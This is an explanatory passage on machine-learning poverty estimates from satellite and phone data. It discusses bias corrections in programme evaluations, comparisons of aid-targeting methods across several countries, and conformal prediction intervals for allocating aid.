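Rambachan and colleagues also show that the estimate can have the wrong sign if *k* varies. Suppose a programme adds 4 points in hill villages and takes 2 away in an equal number of valley villages, for an average gain of 1 point. If *k* is 0.2 in the hills and 0.8 in the valleys, the estimate is (0.8 − 1.6)/2, or a loss of 0.4 points.

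### Electricity in Uganda

An evaluation of Uganda's power grid shows how much attenuation can matter. In *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021) compared communities within 2 km of power lines built in 2011 or 2012 with communities that still had no grid access in 2016. They trained a neural network on DHS clusters from 25 African countries and used it to predict each community's asset wealth for every year from 2006 to 2016. No survey had followed the same communities over those years.

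The government did not choose the communities at random, so those that got electricity might already have been getting richer faster. Ratledge and colleagues therefore estimated how wealthy the connected communities would have become without the grid. One of their methods, matrix completion, puts the data in a table with a row for each community and a column for each year. It treats the connected communities' wealth without electricity as missing entries and fills them in from patterns in the rest. Another method matches connected communities with a weighted combination of unconnected ones that had followed a similar path before 2011.

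To limit attenuation, they trained the network to minimize both the usual squared error and the average error within each fifth of the wealth distribution. The network could then no longer reduce its total error by overestimating the poorest fifth and underestimating the richest.

With this penalty, matrix completion gave an effect of 0.22 units on the study's wealth index (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.37), or 0.17 standard deviations. Wealth grew more than twice as fast in connected communities as in the others. Without the penalty, the estimate was 0.13, about 60% of the preferred estimate. Its interval, from −0.04 to 0.24, included zero, which would have left open whether electricity had any effect. Yet the network without the penalty had the higher R², so the model that scores best on the usual accuracy test may be worse for evaluating a programme.

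Leaving all Ugandan surveys out of the training data hardly changed the estimated effect, although R² within Uganda fell from 0.63 to 0.50. This is encouraging for countries without surveys, but it shows only that two versions of the same method agree. A simpler comparison using only the surveyed clusters gave a similar effect, but with a wide interval that included zero.

Experiments in Kenya found little benefit from connecting individual households to electricity. Ratledge and colleagues suggest that connecting a whole community may do more, for instance by creating jobs for people whose own homes are not connected. Their estimates do not show whether this explanation is right.

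### Correcting the estimates afterwards

Researchers who only have a finished wealth map cannot change how the model behind it was trained. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud therefore looked for corrections that a map's makers could supply with the map.

Their simplest method, linear calibration, estimates *k* and *m* by regressing the predictions on measured wealth in survey clusters not used to train the model. The corrected value is (*ŷ* − *m*)/*k*. In the example, dividing the apparent effect of 3 by 0.6 restores the 5 points. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.6, so the estimate has the right size but is no more likely to be statistically significant.

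Linear calibration assumes that shrinkage follows a straight line, that *k* is the same in the trial as in the calibration clusters, and that the noise is unrelated to the programme. Noise in the surveys can also make the calibration overcorrect. In an earlier example, predictions had a slope of 0.70 against survey values but 0.875 against true wealth. A true effect of 5 points would then appear as 4.375, and dividing by 0.70 would give 6.25.

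Tweedie's correction drops the straight line and uses the distribution of the predictions:

corrected value = (*ŷ* + σ² × slope of log *p* at *ŷ*) / *k*.

Here *p* is the density of predictions in the treated or control group, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The method assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, has the same variance everywhere, and is unrelated to either wealth or the programme. Suppose a group's predictions follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 and a variance of 50, and σ² is 20. Before the division by *k*, a prediction of 40 moves down by 20 × 10/50 = 4 points, and a prediction of 20 moves up by 4.

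Prediction-powered inference requires new interviews. Researchers survey some of the villages in the trial, calculate how far the predictions there are off, and correct the whole group:

group average = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted) in the surveyed villages.

If predictions in the example are 2 points too low in surveyed treated villages and correct in surveyed control villages, the corrected effect is 3 + 2 = 5. This correction needs no assumption about *k* or the shape of the noise, but the surveyed villages must be representative of their groups. If the survey is small, the correction is imprecise.

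Pettersson and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with true effects between −2 and 2. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects increase by the same amount as true ones.

| Method | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Penalty during training, as in Uganda | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% surveyed | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Linear calibration | 1.01 | 0.05 |
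| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simulation favours the corrections that need no new data. Those corrections assume that the programme does not change how a village of a given wealth looks, and the simulation guarantees this by generating the "images" from wealth alone.

On real DHS data from Africa, the ordinary model had an R² of about 0.75 and a slope of 0.79 against measured wealth. Adding the penalty during training raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70. For district averages, Tweedie's correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on the International Wealth Index.

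It is unclear why Tweedie's correction worked here. Pettersson and colleagues set *k* to 1 in these tests, which leaves only the adjustment based on the density. But when *p* is a group's own density, the upward and downward adjustments cancel exactly, so the group's average stays the same. They appear to have estimated the density from the training data instead. Using that density with the plus sign in the published formula would pull the averages toward the centre and make the shrinkage worse. Their results moved away from the centre, so the calculation they ran seems to differ from the formula they printed. It would be worth checking the code before using the method.

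They then compared surveyed villages in districts that had World Bank or Chinese aid projects with villages in other districts, first using measured wealth and then predicted wealth. They scored the agreement between the two sets of results, with 1 being perfect. Uncorrected predictions scored 0.958, with an average error of 0.69 points. Prediction-powered inference with 10% of the labels scored 0.981, with an error of 0.73, and Tweedie's correction scored 0.998, with an error of 0.57. With more labels, prediction-powered inference became the most accurate.

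These comparisons show that predictions reproduce large differences between districts, but not whether a model can detect a programme's effect. Villages in districts with Chinese transport projects, for example, were 20.2 points wealthier than others. A project could hardly have raised wealth that much in a few years, so most of the gap must have existed before. Detecting a small change within a district is much harder than reproducing a gap that large.

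The same example shows that *k* is not a fixed property of a model. The uncorrected predictions put the gap at 18.8 points, or 93% of the measured gap, although the model's slope across clusters was only 0.79. Dividing by 0.79 would have given 23.8 points, which is further from the measured gap than the uncorrected figure. *k* could well be much lower for change over time than for levels. If a well-fitted model has an R² of 0.3 for change, a village that gained 10 points more than average would typically appear to have gained only 3 more.

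### When the programme changes how wealth looks

Every correction based on old survey data assumes that a village made richer by the programme will look like villages that were already that rich. A road-building programme violates this assumption. If the model treats roads as a sign of wealth, predicted wealth will rise as soon as the road is built, even if nobody has earned anything from it.

Ratledge and colleagues took two precautions in Uganda to avoid counting electrification itself as wealth. They left household electricity out of the wealth index, and they used only daytime images with 30-metre pixels, in which power lines are hardly visible. If they had used images of night lights, new street lamps would have counted as wealth. However, if shops and houses are built along a new power line, a model may still predict more wealth even if the existing residents own no more than before.

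A cash-transfer trial in Kenya shows how large this kind of error can be. The charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to eligible households in 328 randomly chosen villages, while another 325 villages served as controls. Only households living under thatched roofs were eligible. Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact*, trained a network to outline every building in images with 30-centimetre pixels and classified the roofs by colour. They then compared squares of land about 100 metres wide that had the same number of eligible households but different numbers of recipients.

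Each transfer increased the area covered by buildings by 7.9 m² and the area under tin roofs by 13.6 m². It had no detectable effect on night lights, although the trial's survey found large gains in food spending, possessions and housing.

Huang and colleagues converted these areas into wealth using the control households, for whom they had both survey answers and images. Among them, $100 of additional wealth went along with about 1.9 m² of additional building, so 7.9 m² corresponds to roughly $425. This is the same idea as linear calibration, with building area in place of predicted wealth. (The amounts are adjusted for local prices, which makes the transfer itself worth $1,871.)

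| Source of the estimate | Effect of one transfer on wealth |
|---|---|
| Household survey | $556 (95% interval $485 to $626) |
| Building area | $425 ($61 to $788) |
| Tin-roof area | about twice the survey estimate |
| Night lights | slightly below zero, very imprecise |

The estimate from tin roofs is far too high because the programme changed the relationship between tin roofs and wealth. Households knew they had qualified because their roofs were thatched, and many seem to have understood the money as a suggestion to replace the thatch. Recipients had more tin roofing than control households with the same wealth. A neural network trained to predict wealth from the whole image could easily have relied on roofs and made the same mistake without anyone being able to tell.

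The estimate from building area is close to the survey's, but its interval runs from almost no effect to well above the survey estimate. The researchers also knew the survey result. Without a survey, they would have had two estimates, one more than twice the other, and only the argument about roofs to help them choose. That argument is convincing here, but the distortion may be less obvious in other programmes. The images cost less than a cent per household, compared with $18 to $300 for an interview, but converting the image measurements to dollars still depended on the trial's own interviews. Some programmes, such as those that improve teaching, may also have no visible effect on buildings for many years.

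### Testing the link

Comparing features in this way can serve as a formal test. Rambachan and colleagues start from the assumption that villages with the same outcome look the same whether or not they were in the programme. For an outcome such as whether a village is poor, they show that

effect on the share of poor villages = effect on an image feature / difference in that feature between poor and other villages.

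Suppose a feature averages 0.60 in poor villages and 0.40 in others, and the programme lowers its overall average by 0.02. If the average within each group has stayed the same, the share of poor villages has fallen by 0.02/0.20, or 10 percentage points. Any feature that distinguishes poor villages from others should give the same answer, so if two features disagree by more than chance would explain, that assumption is wrong. Comparing tin roofs with building area in Kenya is an informal example of this test. The test needs no interviews in the trial, but it cannot detect a programme that distorts all the features in the same way.

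Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on an experiment in Andhra Pradesh, India, that introduced biometric payment cards for welfare benefits. They had measured outcomes for all 291 subdistricts but set aside those from the 155 where they compared villages with and without early access to the cards. They used outcomes from the other 136 and from villages outside the study to relate poverty to night lights and MOSAIKS features. For three measures of poverty, their estimates of the cards' effect had the same sign as those from the full data and were of similar size. Compared with the full data, the confidence interval was about as long for consumption and 31% longer for one of the income measures.

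Prediction-powered inference was impossible here because none of the villages with usable outcomes had received the cards early. It can also give wrong estimates if the labels come from another region or year, where the model's errors may differ. In simulations based on the Indian data, subtracting average predictions gave 95% intervals that in some cases never contained the true effect, while the intervals from Rambachan and colleagues' method contained it about 95% of the time.

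Because the outcomes had been measured, Rambachan and colleagues could also check the assumption by comparing images of villages with the same poverty status but different access to the cards. They found no significant difference for either income measure, but a marginally significant one for consumption, the measure closest to official poverty rates. The cards may therefore have slightly changed how poverty by that measure looks in satellite images. This check requires measured outcomes from villages in the programme, so a satellite evaluation still needs some interviews there.

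## Does aid targeted by these models reach the poorest?

An agency that can't afford to help everyone has to choose recipients, which aid workers call targeting. It can choose areas and pay everyone in them, or choose individual people or households. Satellite maps only suit choosing areas, because they give neighbours the same estimate. Phone records differ between neighbours, so researchers have mainly tested them for choosing people.

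A model that misses half of the poorest people can still be the best option if every available alternative misses more. The simplest alternative is to pay everyone the same small amount. Another is to pay everyone in the districts that look poorest in a survey. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use a proxy means test, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). This is a formula that estimates a household's consumption from traits a surveyor can observe, such as housing and assets. It requires an interview with every household or a full register that already contains the answers, and a poor country may have neither in an emergency.

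Researchers usually compare these selection rules by simulation. They apply each rule to people whose welfare was measured in a survey and count how many of the poorest it would select. The exclusion errors below all come from such simulations, not from audits of who received money.

### Choosing wards in Nigeria

When the pandemic began, Nigeria's government wanted to pay emergency cash to poor people, but it had no comprehensive register, and its best poverty data were broken down only by the 37 states. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) tested whether a poverty map based on satellite imagery could help the government choose among 8,808 wards, the smallest administrative areas.

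They used the Nigerian part of the map by Chi and colleagues, which draws on satellite images and connectivity data, and averaged its estimates over the population of each ward. For comparison, they made a second map directly from the 2018 DHS, one of the surveys used for the first map. The DHS included households in only 13.8% of wards, so they had to fill in estimates for the rest.

Another survey, of 22,110 households in 2018 and 2019, provided the measured welfare. It recorded consumption, but Smythe and Blumenstock ranked the households by an asset index. They counted the lowest 40.5% as poor and the lowest 8.2% as extremely poor, to match the national poverty rates based on consumption. The table shows what share of payments would reach each group if a programme had enough money to pay a tenth of that group.

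| Areas chosen | Poor, satellite map | Poor, survey map | Extremely poor, satellite map | Extremely poor, survey map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 68% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Local government areas | 86% | 82% | 39% | 30% |
| Wards | 92% | 79% | 41% | 31% |

The survey map is better for choosing states, which the DHS sample was designed to represent, but the satellite map is better for smaller areas, mainly because it covers all of them. The two maps were equally good in the wards where the DHS had interviewed people, with 92% of payments reaching the poor. The size of the satellite map's advantage also depends on how an analyst fills the gaps in the survey map. Another method raised the share of payments reaching the poor from 79% to 87% when the survey map was used to choose wards.

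If a programme for 7.3 million people chose recipients using the satellite map, it would pay 6.75 million poor people and 0.60 million others. If it used the survey map, it would pay 5.79 million poor people and 1.56 million others, nearly a million fewer poor people. The exclusion error, which is the share of poor people the programme misses, would fall only from 92% with the survey map to 91% with the satellite map, because Nigeria had about 73.5 million poor people and the programme could pay only a tenth of them.

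The government chose the satellite map for a programme that began paying the urban poor in January 2021 and was meant to reach a million recipients. The national figures may overstate the map's accuracy for this programme, because such maps tend to rank places less accurately within towns than across a whole country.

### Choosing people in Togo

Togo combined the two approaches, using a satellite map to choose areas and then phone records to choose people within them. Its emergency programme, Novissi, began in April 2020 by paying informal workers in and around the capital. The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but its last census, from 2011, contained no data on wealth. With the charity GiveDirectly, it used the map by Chi and colleagues to pick the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. It had enough money to pay about 29% of the people who registered there.

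In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they chose among them. In September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers who seemed to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's poverty from both phone operators' records, then applied it to the other subscribers. They compared this method with other rules the government could have used, and repeated the analysis for a hypothetical national programme using an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019.

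| Selection rule | Share of the poorest 29% selected, rural programme | Share selected, imaginary national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 22% | 24% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers | 41% | 52% |
| **Phone model** | **47%** | **50%** |
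| Asset index, from a full register | 30% | 54% |
| Ten-question scorecard, from a full register | no data | 60% |
| Proxy means test, from a full register | no data | 63% |

In the rural programme, the phone model improved considerably on what the government had planned, but it still missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. This exclusion error was 67% for paying everyone in the poorest cantons and 61% for paying everyone in the poorest prefectures.

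Targeting by phone use loses nearly all its advantage in the national programme, where targeting poor cantons works almost as well and targeting farm workers works slightly better. Across the whole country, canton and occupation help distinguish poor people from richer ones. Within the 100 poorest cantons, most people are poor and many of them farm, so differences in phone use are more informative.

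The figure of 47% also depends on a weak measure of poverty. A phone interview is too short to measure consumption, so the researchers ranked people by a proxy means test. That test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, but a version fitted only to rural households explained 17%. Many of the people it classified as poorest in the 100 cantons therefore probably weren't the poorest. The test also takes the prefecture into account, which favours the rule that selects whole prefectures. The phone model may have benefited too, because the places where people made calls were among its most important features.

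The national simulation avoids this problem because it measures consumption directly. In it, the phone model missed 50% of the poorest. A proxy means test, which Togo could not use because it had no register, would have missed 37%. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers fitted the test to the same survey they used to evaluate it, whereas a government normally applies a formula that is several years old to answers that may also be old.

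Phone models also become less accurate over time. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were about 18 months out of date, the share of the poorest people selected fell by 10–14%. This loss was nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over targeting by area. The programme worked as well as it did partly because the survey ended just before payments began.

Compared with uniform payments, selection pays off if the programme values a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. The researchers used a common formula for this, in which the welfare of a person who consumes *y* and receives *b* is

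−1 / (2(*y* + *b*)²).

With this formula, raising consumption by $0.50 a day adds about 19 times as much welfare for someone living on $1 as for someone living on $3. The $4 million budget would have been enough to give $26 to each of the 154,238 registrants, or $89 to 29% of them. Every selection rule did better than the uniform payment if the programme chose the right number of recipients. But the 19-to-1 weight is a value judgement, and a smaller weight would favour uniform payments more.

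### People without phones in Afghanistan

The Togolese simulations included only people with phones, because nobody else could receive the money. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when a programme can also pay people without phones.

The researchers used data from an Afghan programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province. Villagers had first ranked each other's households by wealth. Officials and a local charity then visited the poorest and accepted those that met at least three of six criteria, such as having no man who earned an income or having school-age children who worked for pay. The researchers matched 535 households to phone records, and 27% of these were ultra-poor by the programme's definition.

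Choosing the same number of households from the phone records would have missed 58% of the ultra-poor, compared with 51% for an asset index and 55% for measured consumption. The three methods performed similarly, but none performed well. The sample had fewer than 150 ultra-poor households, so part of the difference between methods could be chance. Consumption did badly because the programme did not define ultra-poverty by consumption. A widow who begs could count as ultra-poor even if she ate more in the week of the survey than a neighbour with land and a working husband.

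The methods misclassified the same households only slightly more often than expected by chance, which suggests that each adds some information. A combination of all three ranked an ultra-poor household as poorer than another household 78% of the time, compared with 68% for phone records alone.

When the researchers included households without phones, the result depended on where the programme ranked them. In the survey, 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others. If the programme accepted these households first and then used phone records to fill the remaining places, it did about as well as one using assets or consumption. If it put them last, as a programme based only on phone records does, it did barely better than choosing at random.

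Putting people without phones first works only where they are much poorer than everyone else and cannot easily hide a phone. It would also fail if the records came from only one operator, because the programme could not tell someone without a phone from another operator's customer. In the full Afghan sample, only 16% of households had matching records, and phone-based selection was ineffective.

Even where everyone has a phone, phone records may only help exclude some better-off people from aid, since in Haiti they gave almost no information about differences within the poorest third.

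### Phones, questionnaires and neighbours in Bangladesh

The most complete comparison comes from Cox's Bazar in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in communities that host Rohingya refugees. It used phone records to look for the poorest 21%. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with a proxy means test and with neighbours' knowledge of who is poor.

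The researchers began with a census of about 106,000 households and measured consumption in a random sample of 5,006. All four phone operators supplied data on the households that had agreed, so no network was missing. The researchers trained the phone model and the proxy means test on three quarters of the sample, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

The community ranking followed a procedure from BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, 12 to 25 residents from different backgrounds met and placed a card for every household on a string, in order of wealth. The residents knew that the poorest fifth would receive a small payment. In a separate exercise, people privately rated the wealth of eight randomly chosen neighbours and of their own household.

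| Method | Share of the poorest 21% selected | Exclusion error | Rank correlation with consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Choosing areas with a deprivation map | 24% | 76% | 0.09 |
| Community ranking | 26% | 74% | 0.15 |
| Private ratings | 31% | 69% | 0.32 |
| Phone model | 32% | 68% | 0.23 |
| Asset index | 40% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Ten-question scorecard | 42% | 58% | 0.51 |
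| Proxy means test | 52% | 48% | 0.65 |

The figures do not support GiveDirectly's claim that the phone method "rivaled traditional surveys on accuracy". Targeting by phone records identified 11 percentage points more of the poorest than random selection would have, while the proxy means test identified 31 points more. A scorecard with ten questions, about things such as the walls, the toilet and whether the household has a fan, was also clearly better than the phone method, which used 1,578 features.

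Some of the gap reflects favourable conditions for the proxy means test, because the researchers used 45 household traits, including some that people could easily misreport, and applied the formula immediately. Still, the gap was large enough that the methods ranked in the same order in every kind of neighbourhood they examined.

The deprivation map was of little use because all the areas were in three neighbouring subdistricts, where most of the inequality is between households in the same village. In Nigeria, by contrast, a programme can choose between very different regions. The map also combined satellite data with other statistics and gave only one value for each union, an area containing many villages, so the test is weak evidence about what a more detailed map could do.

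The poor result for the community ranking is more surprising, because residents know far more about their neighbours than a phone company does. Their public ranking also identified low consumption less well than their private ratings did. Some knowledge may get lost in a meeting, or the residents may have considered things other than consumption. For example, they were more likely than the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers. Aiken and colleagues had asked them for the households with the lowest socio-economic status rather than the lowest consumption, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about who is poor. The study found no evidence that the meetings systematically left out ethnic minorities or isolated households.

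### When a less accurate method delivers more

Money spent on choosing recipients leaves less to give them. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a presentation of the Bangladeshi results by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, gives the costs of each method. The consumption survey used to train the phone model cost about $46,600, and each additional household cost almost nothing. The proxy means test cost about $52,900 for its survey plus $1.25 for each household screened. That screening cost is unusually low, and $4 per household is more typical. The community ranking cost $19,300 plus $2.33 per household.

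Suppose an agency has to find the poorest 21% of 100,000 households, and the methods are as accurate as they were in Bangladesh. The agency pays equal amounts to 21,000 households, and a proxy means test costs $4 per household, which is typical. The table shows how much money reaches the poorest 21% with budgets of $1 million and $5 million, ignoring the cost of making the payments.

| | Uniform payments | Community ranking | Phone model | Proxy means test |
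|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of choosing | $0 | $252,300 | $46,600 | $452,900 |
| **Budget of $1 million** | | | | |
| Left for payments | $1,000,000 | $747,700 | $953,400 | $547,100 |
| Reaches the poorest 21% | $210,000 | $194,000 | $305,000 | $284,000 |
| **Budget of $5 million** | | | | |
| Left for payments | $5,000,000 | $4,747,700 | $4,953,400 | $4,547,100 |
| Reaches the poorest 21% | $1,050,000 | $1,234,000 | $1,585,000 | $2,364,000 |

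With $1 million, the phone model delivers the most to the poor, although it selects far fewer of them. The proxy means test uses up almost half the budget before anyone gets paid. With $5 million, the interviews take only 9% of the budget and the test is clearly better. If *B* is the budget, *C* the cost of choosing and *s* the share of payments that reaches the poor, the phone model delivers more whenever

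*s*(phone) × (*B* − *C*(phone)) > *s*(test) × (*B* − *C*(test)).

In this example, the two methods perform equally well at a budget of about $1.1 million, or $11 per household screened. If each interview costs $1.25, they perform equally well at about $4 per household.

Blumenstock and colleagues compared welfare instead of dollars, using a formula that gives more weight to the poorest. By this measure, phone records were better in Bangladesh when the budget was below $4 per household screened, or below $15 if interviews cost $4. The corresponding limits in Togo were higher, at $31 and $51, because the phone model there was closer in accuracy to the proxy means test. When they applied their results to data on social assistance budgets around the world, the proxy means test was better in 66 countries and phone records in 10. In 19 others, the answer depended on the cost of interviews.

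Blumenstock and colleagues calculate that a proxy means test would have produced more welfare than phone-based targeting in GiveDirectly's Bangladeshi programme, which paid out roughly $6.6 million, or more than $60 for each household in the census. Interviewers had visited each household for about 15 minutes anyway to register it, about as long as a typical scorecard takes. The Afghan programme had a budget of about $100 for every household it screened, and proxy means testing would have taken only 4% of that, so there was little to gain from a cheaper method.

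The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. It excludes the hours residents spend in interviews and meetings and the cost of developing the phone model, and it assumes that operators supply their records for free. If an agency asks everyone for consent in person, phone-based selection costs nearly as much as interviews. A government can also use the same interviews for several programmes over several years, which spreads their cost but makes the answers less accurate.

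Speed can matter more than cost or accuracy. Interviewing every household takes months, while the Togolese survey took two weeks and researchers can train a model on phone data in a few more. When families have lost their income in a lockdown, aid that arrives now may help them more than better-targeted aid that arrives next year.

### Barriers to enrolment

In Togo, the model could select only people who had enrolled, and most had not. To enrol, a person had to hear about the programme, have a voter card and a SIM card, and answer a few questions through text menus on a phone. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to enrol, and 72% of them succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

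Among people who enrolled successfully, the phone model selected 61% of the poorest. If poor voters enrolled at the same rate as others, the programme selected about 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.61 = 18% of them. A perfect model would have raised this to 29%. Full enrolment with the same model would have raised it to between 47% and 61%, given enough money. A radio campaign or someone in each village to help with the menus might therefore have done more for the poorest than a better algorithm.

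The programme also required a phone number with recent activity, because the model relies on phone records. Yet 27% of registrations came from SIM cards that had not been used to make a call or send a text in the previous seven months. Some people had probably bought a card to register, and others may have used a spare one.

Women faced a particular disadvantage, since only 33% of rural women had a phone in the 2018–19 survey, compared with 71% of rural men. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested this only on heads of household with matching phone records. The test therefore left out women who had no phone and women whose husbands headed the household.

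### The poor in areas classed as rich

A programme that chooses whole areas misses every poor person who lives outside them, even if its map is perfect. For example, a district might have ten wards of 10,000 people, with a poverty rate of 70% in one ward and 20% in each of the others. A programme that used a perfect map to choose one ward would pick the poorest, and 70% of its payments would go to poor people. But that ward has only 7,000 of the district's 25,000 poor people, so the programme would miss 72% of them (its exclusion error).

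This is why both maps of Nigeria did so much worse at finding the extremely poor, who live all over the country. With the better map, 59% of the payments meant for them would go to someone else. Choosing areas also favoured some social groups over others. Even with the measured wealth of each ward, it gave too little to households headed by women and to Igbo speakers, and too much to Hausa speakers, relative to the number of poor households in each group. The satellite map had similar biases, so a more accurate model would not have removed them. (Overestimating the wealth of rural places, as models tend to do, adds a further bias.)

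Togo's method had the same gap in its first step. The 47% figure covers only people in the 100 selected cantons, so it leaves out the poor in the other 297 and any mistakes in choosing the cantons. The satellite map's estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the cantons' average consumption in the survey. The true correlation is probably higher, because the survey interviewed few households in many cantons.

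Changing the rule for dividing money between places may also affect which families get help more than it affects the programme's overall results. *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* simulated several rules for dividing a fixed budget among localities and examined the households that would get help under some rules but not others. These households differed markedly in background and economic constraints, but the programme reduced their deprivation by similar amounts whichever rule had selected them.

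### Changing behaviour to qualify

People may try to look poor to qualify for aid. If a programme uses phone records, they could make fewer calls, or register with a rarely used SIM card and keep another for everyday use. Simple rules are the easiest to exploit. If a programme paid the people who spent least on their phones, a rule tested in Togo, people would soon learn to spend less. Giving priority to people without phones, which worked well in the Afghan data, would reward anyone who hid a phone. None of these studies measured such behaviour, because their surveys and phone records were collected before people could know how the model would select them.

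Selecting whole wards makes this harder, since one family can hardly change how its ward looks from space, though it can still falsely claim to live in a selected one.

Targeting can also lead people to act in ways that make them poorer. Devpolicy describes evidence from Indonesia, where the government gave cash to poor households after cutting fuel subsidies. In later rounds, it ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. In the first year after those rounds, employment fell by about 2% and formal employment by about 8%. Fewer recipients moved into formal jobs, possibly because they feared that a registered job would disqualify them from the next payment. The number leaving formal jobs did not rise significantly. The effects were modest and faded quickly. A review of seven randomised trials in six countries also found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage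 adults from working.

Nobody has established whether a machine-learning model would make this better or worse. If people cannot work out how the model selects recipients, they cannot adjust their behavior to it. But they might also avoid anything that could look like prosperity, such as a formal job or a smartphone. Aiken and colleagues note in their Afghan study that a complex model is harder to manipulate than a published list of criteria, but also harder to audit, and that a family the model rejects has no practical way to show that the decision was wrong.

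## How can aid be allocated when the estimates are uncertain?

A programme can avoid some wrong rejections by sending interviewers to places with doubtful estimates before it decides. To identify them, it needs a prediction interval for each place, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 90%. According to the Center for Global Development, economists evaluating the World Bank's research had already criticised its census-based poverty maps in 2005 because their accuracy was in doubt. They wrote that users should ideally be able to judge whether a map is accurate enough for purposes such as distributing relief funds.

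### Wide intervals from an accurate model

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, calculated such intervals for satellite estimates across Africa and used them to design a rule for allocating aid. They trained a neural network on Landsat images and night lights to predict the average IWI of DHS clusters, using data from nearly 68,000 clusters in 38 countries. The model's R² was 0.75, compared with 0.56 to 0.76 in eight earlier papers, but its median 90% interval was 28.7 IWI points wide.

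Both figures describe the same errors. R² is high because the errors are small compared with the differences between neighbourhoods, and those differences are very large. If wealth has a standard deviation of *S* and the errors follow a bell curve,

width of a 90% interval = 3.29 × *S* × √(1 − R²).

With an *S* of 20 and an R² of 0.75, the interval is 33 points wide. To halve it, a model would need an R² of 0.94.

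Around the average of all the surveys, the median interval runs from 18.1 to 46.8, a range that includes 40% of the neighbourhoods in the data. Under Global Data Lab's formula, the farm family in the first table, with its earth floor, open pit and no electricity, would score 17, near the bottom of that range, if it had one sleeping room instead of two. The roadside family, which has electricity and a cement floor, would score 47, near the top, if it also had a television and a latrine with a slab. An agency with only the interval could not tell which of these families is typical of a village.

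Noise in the survey averages explains little of the width. If households in a neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 25 of them has a standard error of only 2 points. Displaced coordinates may explain more, because they cause some images to show the wrong place.

### Conformal prediction

The network produces a first version of each interval. It receives the images and a percentile, and predicts the value below which that percentage of similar-looking neighbourhoods should fall. Its predictions for the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90% interval. For the 95th percentile, training penalises a prediction that is one point too low 19 times as heavily as one that is one point too high. This pushes the prediction up until about 19 in 20 measured values lie below it.

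In neighbourhoods held out of training, these intervals contained the measured value only 79.5% of the time, so they missed it about twice as often as they should have. Conformal prediction corrects this with a calibration set, a group of surveyed neighbourhoods not used to train the model. In the simplest version, researchers predict the wealth of each calibration neighbourhood, calculate how far the prediction is from the measured value, and sort these errors by size.

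Suppose there are 19 calibration neighbourhoods and the three largest errors are 14, 16 and 23 points. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 18th smallest error, which is 16. A new neighbourhood with a prediction of 30 therefore gets an interval from 14 to 46.

Adding the new neighbourhood makes 20 errors in total. If it comes from the same population as the other 19, its error is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. In 18 of these 20 cases, or 90%, its error is no larger than 16. In general, with *n* calibration neighbourhoods and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the *k*th smallest error, where

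*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

This works for any model and any shape of error. A bad model has large errors, so its intervals are wide.

A single margin for all places would ignore that the network is more certain about some than others. Pettersson and colleagues therefore start from the network's own interval and calculate how far the measured value lies outside it:

error = max(lower bound − measured value, measured value − upper bound).

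If the network's interval is 22 to 40 and the measured value is 44, the error is 4. If the value lies inside the interval, the error is negative. They sort these errors and choose one as before, then move both ends of every interval outward by that amount. In their tests, the corrected intervals contained the measured value 90.0% of the time.

### Above, below or indeterminate

An agency may only need to know whether a neighbourhood is below a poverty line. It could classify the neighbourhood as "below" or "above" if the whole interval is on that side of the line, and as "indeterminate" if the interval contains the line. But an ordinary prediction interval is more cautious than this decision requires. If a village has a measured IWI of 8 and an interval from 12 to 17, the interval misses the measured value, but the agency would still correctly classify the village as below a line of 20.

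Pettersson and colleagues' rule, conformalized thresholding, guards only against errors that change the decision. A poor neighbourhood can be wrongly classified as above the line only if its lower bound is too high, so they calibrate the lower bound using only poor neighbourhoods. They calibrate the upper bound using neighbourhoods above the line.

Suppose the calibration set contains 19 poor neighbourhoods, and the agency accepts wrongly classifying 10% of poor neighbourhoods as "above". It sorts the 19 lower bounds and takes the 18th smallest, say 17, as the cutoff. A new neighbourhood counts as "above" only if its lower bound is higher than 17. By the same argument about ranks, this happens to at most 10% of poor neighbourhoods. The cutoff can be below the poverty line of 20 because the network's lower bounds were lower than the 10% limit required.

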